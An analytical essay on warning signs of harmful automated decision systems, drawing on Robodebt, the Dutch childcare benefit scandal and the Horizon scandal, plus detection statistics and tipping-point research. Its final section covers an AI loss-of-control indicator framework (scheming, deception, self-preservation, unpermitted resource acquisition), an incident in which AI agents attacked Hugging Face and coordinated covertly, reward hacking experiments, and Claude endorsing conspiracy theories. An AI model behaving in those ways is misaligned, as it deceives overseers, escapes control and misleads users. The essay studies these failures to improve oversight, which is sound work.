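The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the family was entitled to it. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model was a self-learning algorithm, so it could change how it scored applications without anyone programming the change. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. People without it received higher risk scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). Officials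 checked the riskiest applications by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for a score.

The score selected applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones. A parent can get an application wrong by misjudging next year's working hours, so a high score was weak evidence of fraud.

The checks that such a model prompts can also seem to confirm its risk scores. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain an error. Officials check half of the first group's applications and 5% of the second's. They will find about 50 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. If the model treats unchecked applications as correct, it will rate the first group as ten times as risky, although both groups have the same error rate. Nobody has established publicly how far this happened in the Dutch model.

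A high score led to an investigation, but a strict repayment rule then caused most of the harm. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document the last €100 of its own contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also refused the usual payment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the algorithm a small but important and neglected aspect of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency. A Politico article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children. In 2012, before the model existed, she received a bill of more than €100,000, and she spent nine years dealing with it.

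| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax authority introduces the risk model |
| 2014 | Officials stop payments to about 300 parents who used one childcare agency; the lawyer Eva González Pérez takes up their cases |
| March 2017 | A lawyer inside the tax authority advises that it acted wrongly and should compensate parents |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the authority's treatment of these families |
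| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandons the strict repayment rule |
| July 2020 | The data-protection authority finds that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry publishes *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |

By then the tax authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The parliamentary inquiry also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the repayment rule for years.

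### How Horizon turned shortfalls into thefts

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run Post Office branches under contract. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should be holding. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash. If the count was below Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall.

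One fault that the High Court (2019) examined shows how software could create a shortfall. In 2015 a subpostmaster who served Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't move on, so the subpostmaster kept pressing the button, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Horizon's records then showed £24,000 more than the branch had. Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, traced more than 100 similar incidents going back to 2010.

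A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could pay it, agree to owe it, or sign accounts stating that the missing cash was there. In 2005 the Post Office removed the option of setting a disputed sum aside while someone investigated it. Signing untrue accounts is the crime of false accounting, and Post Office investigators often suspected theft as well. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have provided that evidence. An unexplained shortfall therefore counted against the subpostmaster, when it should have prompted a check of the software.

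| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Reviewers at Horizon's supplier find serious weaknesses in its branch-accounting software |
| 2000 | Horizon is running in all branches; the subpostmaster Alan Bates disputes a shortfall |
| 2004 | An expert appointed in a court case criticises Horizon, and the Post Office settles the case |
| 2005 | The Post Office removes the facility for setting disputed sums aside |
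| May 2009 | Computer Weekly publishes the stories of seven subpostmasters |
| July 2013 | Second Sight, a firm the Post Office hired, reports on two faults that affected branch accounts |
| 2015 | The period of wrongful convictions ends |
| 16 December 2019 | The High Court rules that faults in Horizon caused discrepancies in branch accounts |

The Post Office denied in the High Court that Horizon was unreliable and brought counterclaims against the claimants, including for damages for fraud. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which they affected branches. Fujitsu's engineers had logged many of the faults when they occurred.

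About 1,000 people were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In its first findings, published in July 2025, the public inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. The remaining findings were not expected before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, so several of the dates above come from court records and testimony. Victims had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

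The first warning may have come before Horizon. Some branches used a program called Capture between 1992 and 2000, and Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that consultants concluded in 2024 that it was probably faulty too. The government has ordered an investigation of other software from before Horizon.

### Who recorded each sign, and when?

All three problems ended within two months of one another, in late 2019. The end points used here are the halt to debts based on averages alone (November), the Council of State's ruling (October) and the High Court's judgment (December).

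| Sign | Present? | First recorded by | Time before harm began | Time before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | | | | |
| Proxy gap | Yes | Human Services staff, 2014 | At least 6 months | Almost 5 years |
| Few overrides | Yes, by design | A whistle-blower, January 2017 | None | 2 years 10 months |
| Failed audit | Yes | Social Services officials and lawyers, 2014 | At least 6 months | Almost 5 years |
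| Unexplained interaction | No | – | – | – |
| Other warnings | Yes | Front-line staff, early 2016 | None | Over 3½ years |
| **Dutch childcare benefits** | | | | |
| Proxy gap | Probably | Nobody before the end | None | None |
| Few overrides | Unknown | Nobody | – | – |
| Failed audit | Yes | Data-protection authority, July 2020 | None | 9 months too late |
| Unexplained interaction | None known | – | – | – |
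| Other warnings | Yes | Parents and their lawyer, 2014 | None | About 5 years |
| **Horizon** | | | | |
| Proxy gap | Yes, loosely | Subpostmasters, 2000 | None | About 19 years |
| Few overrides | Yes, by design | Subpostmasters, from 2005 | None | About 14 years |
| Failed audit | Yes | The supplier's reviewers, 1998 | About a year | About 21 years |
| Unexplained interaction | Arguably | Subpostmasters, 2000 | None | About 19 years |
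| Other warnings | Yes | Subpostmasters, 2000 | None | About 19 years |

The last column mostly measures how long people ignored a sign. Only three entries show any lead time before the harm began, and all three were internal findings that the public didn't see. Six months was ample for Robodebt, since officials could have cancelled the scheme before it sent any letters.

Some of the entries involve judgement. Horizon kept accounts and didn't optimise anything, so it fits the idea of a proxy gap only loosely. Its balance was a proxy for the money a branch owed, and the subpostmaster's count of the cash was an independent measure. When the two differed, the Post Office trusted the balance. Theft or a mistake could explain the difference in any one branch, but similar disputes at many branches needed another explanation.

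Horizon is also the only case where an unexplained interaction is plausible. One of its faults stopped messages passing between counters in the same branch, so staff could record the same transfer twice. Many shortfalls were never explained. In Robodebt, two agencies' data combined badly, but anyone who knew about the averaging could see why.

Overrides were rare in Robodebt and Horizon because managers had made them difficult. The Robodebt whistle-blower reported that officers could not check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Subpostmasters who entered their own figure in place of Horizon's risked prosecution. People could see these obstacles in the rules and the software without needing an override rate. Human Services partly reversed course in early 2017 by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt from averages,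 but staff still used the same flawed method.

### When giving in counts as proof

The operators of Robodebt and Horizon had figures that seemed to confirm that the systems worked. Human Services reported that about 80% of the Robodebt letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Both sides were reading too much into the figure. When someone didn't reply, the department could average their income and raise a debt, which then counted towards the 80%. The rate could therefore still have been high if every recipient had owed nothing and ignored the letter.

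When subpostmasters repaid shortfalls from their savings, Horizon's balances looked correct. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and the Post Office cited its successful prosecutions as evidence that Horizon was reliable. It also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems.

In both cases, the measure of success came from the system's own output and from people who couldn't effectively dispute it. Staff could have avoided this by picking 200 debts or shortfalls at random, including ones that people had already paid, and recalculating each from payslips or transaction records. Human Services had already done something like this in 2014, and got the 95% figure.

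### Complaints, appeals and front-line staff

Most of the public warnings came from people who dealt with the results case by case. Even a fair and accurate debt programme would attract complaints, so the number of complaints per letter sent is more useful than the total, and what people complain about is more useful still. For example, the Robodebt whistle-blower named five specific errors. One was that the system counted the same income twice when it misidentified an employer, the kind of claim an agency can check in an afternoon.

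A tribunal ruling can be stronger evidence than thousands of complaints, because an independent person has examined the method. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged figure did not prove that a debt existed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier went on to reject averaging in numerous cases. The scheme still continued until 2019. Because the tribunal didn't routinely publish these decisions, the department could accept each defeat without appealing and keep using averaging on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring such rulings to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal's successor publish the significant ones.

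Appeals can also give false reassurance. For years the Dutch Council of State upheld the rule that ruined families, so each parent's loss there made the tax authority's position look stronger. Convictions in English criminal courts similarly made Horizon look more reliable. Judges in both countries were deciding individual cases and had limited information about how many similar ones there were.

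Front-line staff could see the pattern more clearly. One of them, Colleen Taylor, saw that Robodebt's process didn't collect the information an officer needed to calculate a debt properly. She raised this with her supervisors in early 2016, before the online system went live, and wrote to the head of the department a year later. The Royal Commission found that the head had failed to engage with what she wrote.

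Courts and government lawyers ended all three problems. While a test case was before the Federal Court, Australia's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the scheme were unlawful, and judges made the decisive rulings in the Netherlands and Britain. None of the four signs had led to a correction by itself. Someone with the power to compel an answer had to take up the complaint, and in Britain more than 500 subpostmasters had to sue together before that happened.

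### How much can three failures prove?

Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and Horizon are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often the same signs appear in systems that turn out to be harmless. Suppose one public system in 100 ends in a disaster like these. Suppose also that all of those systems would fail an audit, as would two-thirds of the others, the same failure rate as in the Dutch Court of Audit's risk-based selection of algorithms. A failed audit then raises the probability of disaster only from 1% to about 1.5%.

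These cases also only partly match what Christiano feared. Robodebt and Horizon followed fixed rules, and a competent reader could find their faults. The Dutch model learned from data, but it was a small part of the scandal. People caused most of the delay. Without any incentive from an algorithm, officials removed awkward words from a Cabinet proposal and kept legal advice from an investigator.

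All three problems eventually ended, so none shows a society past the point of correction. The third requirement for steering was partly met, since the people harmed could not readily correct the system. Ministers and executives could have corrected it but chose not to for years. The cases show only that institutions can keep using a harmful system for years after they have good reason to stop. Institutions may do no better when the fault is harder to explain than division by 26.

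A fair test would need a comparable system that showed the same signs and did no lasting harm. No well-documented case fits exactly, but two come fairly close. One is the Australian government's use of income averaging before Robodebt. It relied on the same proxy and tax data, but officers looked at each file, and nothing like the later harm followed. That suggests the gap between the proxy and people's actual income became dangerous when the department removed the checks and greatly increased the number of cases.

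The other comparison is England's school exam grades in 2020. The pandemic had closed schools, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades, partly from each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and teachers could not overrule it. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in the spring, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted its experts to sign. Three of the four signs were arguably present. Students got their results on 13 August, and four days later, on 17 August, the government abandoned the algorithm and let the teachers' grades stand. Some students still lost or had to postpone a university place.

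The algorithm wasn't obviously better than Robodebt's averaging, and some of its reductions were reasonable because teachers had graded generously. But the people affected were in very different circumstances. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them, and an alternative set of grades was ready to use. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time. Many of these people were poor, and each had to work out alone whether the government had made a mistake.

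A better test may be under way in Australia. In October 2026 the federal ombudsman criticised the algorithm that helps decide how much support older people receive at home, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Assessors can't change its result even when they think it clinically wrong, and the public has no meaningful explanation of how it turns assessment answers into a level of care. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The ombudsman found that the agency responsible for the tool had not carried out those on transparency. Since July, assessors have been able to refer suspected errors to the health department. The number of referrals, and the share the department corrects, would show whether the algorithm is often wrong or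 merely hard to question.

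## How early can the signs be detected?

Even people looking for a sign may need months or years to detect it. Small changes show up only in large samples, outcomes can arrive late or never, and a system can influence the outcomes people use to check it. Its behaviour may also change so suddenly that there is no trend to notice. Ecologists have developed a general alarm for sudden change in lakes and other natural systems, but it hasn't proved dependable in financial markets, and automated systems often don't meet the conditions it needs.

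### Small changes need large samples

Robodebt's fault was easy to find because it was so common. Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations, so checking a couple of dozen files would have revealed it. A rise in an error rate from 2% to 3% is much harder to see. In 100 decisions, a checker would expect two errors before the rise and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

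By a common convention, statisticians accept a 5% chance of seeing a change when there is none (5% significance) and a 20% chance of missing a real one (80% power). The number of decisions to check in each period is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and 7.85 reflects the two accepted chances of error. For a rise from 2% to 3%, that means about 3,800 decisions before and another 3,800 after, with each check thorough enough to find any error.

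Few organisations check so thoroughly. If they count only the outputs that reviewers reject, they need far more decisions. The last two rows here use a catch rate of 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's testers rejected:

| What the organisation can see | Change in the rate it sees | Decisions in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Every error | 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| Every error, with a smaller rise | 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
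| Only rejections, none of them mistaken | 0.27% to 0.41% | 29,000 |
| Only rejections, including 1% of correct outputs | 1.25% to 1.38% | 128,000 |

A low catch rate makes the visible rise smaller, and mistaken rejections add noise unrelated to the system's errors. A social media platform may make 128,000 decisions in minutes, but a county child-welfare office could take years to make that many. Even a large organisation can struggle to detect a fault that affects only some people. If they make up 5% of cases, a random sample needs about 76,000 decisions to include 3,800 about them.

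The table's figures also depend on the catch rate staying the same. A fall from 13.6% to 9.1% over the same period would hide the rise completely, however many rejections the organisation counted. The catch rate may well fall when software takes over a job. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had made the error.

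Checking more often only partly solves the problem, because it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, an office that tests every month at 5% significance still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at 1% reduces that to 11%, but raises the sample needed for each test from 3,800 decisions to about 5,700.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These calculations assume that someone can tell whether a decision was wrong, but a lender often has to wait to find out. Suppose a lender starts using new software to approve 500 two-year loans a month. It needs almost eight months to make 3,800 loans and another two years to see how the last of them turn out. If it replaces its software every year, it will have retired that version before all the results are in.

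Other outcomes are never observed. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court can learn whether defendants will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 fail to return. If the judges had released everyone, anywhere from 70 to 370 could have failed to return. Researchers can't safely assume that the 300 detained defendants were like those released, because judges may have noticed something that isn't in the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court.

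Missing outcomes can also make a deteriorating system look better. A lender sees which loans default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. If its software becomes too cautious, defaults fall and the lender may conclude that the software has improved, even though it is rejecting more applicants who would have repaid.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information when courts assign cases to judges at random. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so few of their outcomes are missing, and their defendants should resemble those of other judges. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for this problem and demonstrated in a criminal justice setting. Such methods can get more information from existing outcomes, but evaluators still have to wait two years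 to see whether a two-year loan is fully repaid.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A lender could know whether every borrower repaid and still misread the results if its forecasts affect repayment. Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges more interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the extra cost causes additional defaults equal to half the forecast rate. It forecasts 5% and sees 7.5%. It retrains the software on the new data, forecasts 7.5% and sees 8.75%. The forecast gets closer to the result with each round, until both settle at 10%. The forecast is then accurate, but the default rate is twice what it would have been at the ordinary interest rate.

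Researchers call this performative prediction. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with introducing performative risk, a model's average error on the data that arise when people use it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data leaves it essentially unchanged, as happens with the lender's model at 10%. But the framework doesn't include the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. The lender's forecasts could pass every test of accuracy and stability without anyone learning that the default rate used to be 5%.

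*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect them. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore a particularly poor independent measure for systems whose forecasts people act on.

Conversely, a useful forecast can look wrong in the records if a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the illness. An increase in apparent errors may therefore have an innocent explanation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how such records can then become training data, and a model trained on them could learn to treat high-risk patients as safe. The paper also claims that predictions are performative whenever they concern people, which seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody hears about or acts on changes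 nothing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) rejects the idea that performative prediction is just Goodhart's law, and the lender's case supports this, since the forecast and the default rate end up in perfect agreement rather than diverging.

### Sudden changes

Large samples and patience help detect gradual change. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether harmful change is always gradual. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks in four simulated environments, rewarded them with nine flawed proxies for the real goal, and scored the results against that goal. They mainly varied network size, using larger networks to represent more capable systems.

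| Simulated task | Proxies tested | Larger networks did worse on the goal | Behaviour shifted suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the automated cars in motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let an automated car join the motorway, which slightly slowed the cars already there, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Average speed then rose because most drivers no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the people in that car were stuck.

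The COVID result is less clearly a failure. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because the proxy left out the political damage of restricting people before infections were visible, but many people might prefer that policy. Whether the insulin result is a failure also depends on whose goal counts, since the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but cost more in insulin than they saved in emergency care.

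A good correlation between proxy and goal gave little reassurance. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and goal scores across repeated runs of the same network and found that they usually rose and fell together, even when larger networks did worse on the goal. The motorway example was the only clear exception.

They also tested whether software could catch the bad networks without access to the goal score. Each detector compared an unknown network's choices with those of a smaller network that people had verified as acceptable. A detector's score was how often it would rate a random bad network as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88% on the COVID task but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

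The sudden shifts appeared between networks trained separately, so they don't show that a single system will change suddenly. They are a better model of what could happen when an organisation replaces its system with a more capable one. Later language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues mostly produced smooth curves, but they usually optimised a given model harder, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly compared models of different sizes. Both results could hold if decline is gradual within a version and occasionally sudden between versions.

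Some jumps come from coarse measurement. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. If only completed tasks were recorded, a harmful ability would seem to appear almost from nowhere, even though records of each step could have shown it developing. Similarly, most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in quickly, but agents had been leaving messages for one another for two months.

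### Can one alarm cover every kind of system?

Ecologists have the more ambitious idea of detecting an approaching sudden change without knowing much about its cause. Shallow lakes are a standard example. Water plants help keep a lake clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. As fertiliser washes in, the lake can stay clear for years and then abruptly turn murky. Reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not restore the plants, because they can't grow in murky water. A society that could no longer easily correct its automated systems might be in a similar position.

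In a widely cited 2009 review, Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a tipping point. This is called critical slowing down. A simple model of a tipping point is

dx/dt = r − x²

where x is the state of the system and r is its distance from the tipping point. The healthy state is x = √r, and it disappears when r falls below zero. Near that state, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of λ = 2√r, which approaches zero as r does. When recovery is slow, disturbances pile up, so the variance of x increases. Each reading also becomes more like the one before, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. If random shocks keep the same strength, the model gives these figures:

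| Distance from tipping point (r) | Weeks for half a disturbance to fade | Autocorrelation between weekly readings | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.0625 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to disrupt its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

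Early warning signals depend on fairly strict conditions. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that the system must have the right kind of tipping point and must approach it gradually. A large outside shock, a run of bad luck or a rapid change in conditions can push the system past that point without the usual signals. Analysts also need plenty of readings, evenly spaced for some measures, and the averaging period they choose can affect the result.

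Boettiger and Hastings then measured how often the alarm fails when a system does meet the conditions. They fitted two models to each of three data sets, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 new series from each model. They compared the usual method, which looks for rising variance, with a more demanding one that asks which model fits the data better. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the methods caught these shares of the approaching collapses:

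| Original data | Readings | Rising variance | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice cores | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was practically useless in two of the three cases, because an alarm that sounded at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses. Using rising variance to catch 90% of collapses would mean accepting false alarms in 49% to 93% of stable systems. Comparing models worked much better on the long ice-core record, but Boettiger and Hastings call even these tests a best-case scenario, because the simulated data followed the assumptions behind the alarm.

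Past collapses can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated populations in unchanging conditions and selected 266 that had died out purely by chance. These were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, although nothing had been moving them towards a tipping point. A run of bad luck that ends in collapse tends to produce both patterns as the population falls. A researcher who looked only at historical disasters could therefore mistake bad luck for a successful warning. Studies of famous administrative failures have a similar weakness.

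Financial markets have long records that can be used to test the alarm in a social system. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined major crashes in three American and two European share indices. They found no clear rise in autocorrelation beforehand, so the markets did not appear to be slowing down, but variance did rise. In 115 years of data on the Dow Jones index, they found 16 periods of strongly rising variance. Five came before four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were false alarms.

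That record is better than chance but hard to act on. The warnings began between three months and five years before trouble. Guttal and colleagues counted one as a success even though it had ended more than two years before the 1929 crash. They suggest that the markets were hit by increasingly strong random shocks and were not necessarily close to a tipping point.

Other researchers have reported more success. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* found that patterns of influence between European stock markets switched rapidly back and forth before major shifts. According to *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, most studies of such signals published between 2014 and 2017 found them, and a few did not. This majority may partly reflect which results researchers choose to publish.

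According to Kloor (2009), in *Just Before Collapse*, Scheffer and colleagues themselves thought people might discover where the thresholds lie in systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly, such as lakes and fields. Nobody has repeatedly observed whole societies losing control of their automated systems. Organisations also replace software in steps, so the gradual approach to a threshold that the alarm requires may never happen. The underlying idea could still be useful if applied more directly. If an agency used to correct a known fault in two days and now takes three weeks, correction has become harder, whether or not a tipping point lies ahead.

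### Acting before the effects are clear

David Collingridge described the broader problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses and institutions depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this, so he favoured choices that people could recognise as mistakes and reverse cheaply.

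An organisation can avoid some of the delay by setting aside a comparison group, a random selection of cases that the system doesn't decide. The lender could charge a random group of borrowers the ordinary interest rate and compare their default rate with that of the other borrowers. About 430 borrowers in each group would be enough to tell a 5% default rate from a 10% one, although the lender would still have to wait for the loans to finish. It could also lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software would reject, to find out how many repay.

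Comparison groups cost money and can be unethical; a court, for example, can't release dangerous defendants just to complete its data. If an agency has to introduce a system office by office anyway, it can choose the order at random and use the offices still waiting as a comparison group. The wait has to be long enough for outcomes to appear.

Random re-checks help when reviewers catch few errors. If experts fully re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody challenged, they need 3,800 in each period to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. With tired reviewers, the sample would have to be 29,000 or more. At 20 minutes each, 3,800 re-checks would still take one person about eight months. Random re-checks are therefore most practical where decisions matter enough to justify the work, or where an organisation mainly wants to rule out a large increase in errors.

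Planted errors are a quicker way to check the reviewers. A manager needs only about 100 of them in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, and learns each result as soon as the reviewer responds. But planted errors don't show whether the system itself has got worse.

To detect sudden changes between versions, an organisation can run the new version alongside the old one on the same cases before giving it any authority, then let it decide a small share of cases. Keeping the old version working lets the organisation go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

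All these methods are easiest to arrange early, and good early results make them harder to keep. If borrowers seem to do well under the new software in its first year, managers have a reason to close the comparison group and give everyone the new terms. If the harm takes two years to appear, there will be no unaffected borrowers left for comparison.

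## Who watches for these signs, and what should they record?

No organisation appears to track all four signs. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how much a society depends on AI, a think tank has defined warning levels for dangerous models, and EU law will require companies to monitor some high-risk systems from December 2027. Most of these schemes record how widely people use AI or how often something visibly goes wrong. Few record how many errors reviewers catch, and fewer still compare the proxy a system optimises with an independent measure of its goal.

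### Measuring a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues want statistics offices to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they propose measuring AI's role in policymaking and lobbying, and the complexity of legislation as a stand-in for whether people can understand it.

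These measures mostly concern the third requirement for steering, that people can no longer readily correct a system. A country where AI produced half of GDP would find it hard to switch AI off, but that figure wouldn't show whether the AI served people well. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and where the critical thresholds lie.

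Unsupervised spending is probably the most useful of their measures, because it resembles the share of outputs that nobody reviews, which an override rate leaves out. A company could calculate it from payment records. The complexity of legislation is a weaker measure, because tax codes were long and hard to read before AI, and a short law can have effects that no legislator foresaw. Giving legislators a bill and asking what it would do in ten specific cases would be more informative.

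Financial regulators have started on a narrower version of this task. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates them, set out indicators for monitoring AI in finance, covering dependence on a few AI suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models and data. The board found that authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked data and common definitions. Its indicators could show that many firms' programs are likely to react in the same way, but not how many past disturbances remain unexplained.

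### Warning levels for AI models

Intelligence agencies list in advance the behaviour they would expect before an attack, then record each time they observe it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI models for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
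- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations
- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment during use

The number and seriousness of the observations then determine a warning level:

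| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm |
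| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm |

Goal misgeneralisation comes closest to misaligned optimisation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that learned to reach the right-hand end of each level, where its trainers had always put a coin. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it.

But the framework covers the behaviour of models and leaves out institutions. Robodebt would have stayed at Level 0, because dividing a person's income by 26 involves no scheming or deception by a machine. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over decisions, from losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its limits, but their indicators mostly detect the second.

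The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the framework appeared, is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acted outside their intended limits and broke into another company's systems, which partly fits Level 4. A company classifying its own incident has a reason to choose the lower level, so the rules should settle such cases in advance.

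The levels also depend on incident counts that aren't adjusted for usage, so a level can rise just because companies run more agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and warn that systems may already be in use at scale by the time anyone declares Level 4.

### What moderation records leave out

The EU's Digital Services Act has created a much larger public record. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it has to give the user its reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons to the DSA Transparency Database. Each entry records whether the platform used software to find the post and to make the decision. Researchers can therefore track what share of decisions software made, but not how many of them were right.

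Appeals provide some of the missing evidence, because platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 2% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It has then admitted 6,000 errors, or 0.6% of all removals. The error rate among the other 980,000 removals is unknown, as it is for the insurance denials that patients didn't appeal. Experts could estimate it to within about three percentage points by re-examining 1,000 of those removals at random.

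### A proxy gap inside a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to measuring a proxy gap in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. That would be 76,000 conversations a day in a service that handles 100 million. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

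Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regretting a message Claude had drafted for them, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of the users with false beliefs showed no regret, so a company that relied on ratings and complaints would hear about the regretted messages but seldom about the false beliefs.

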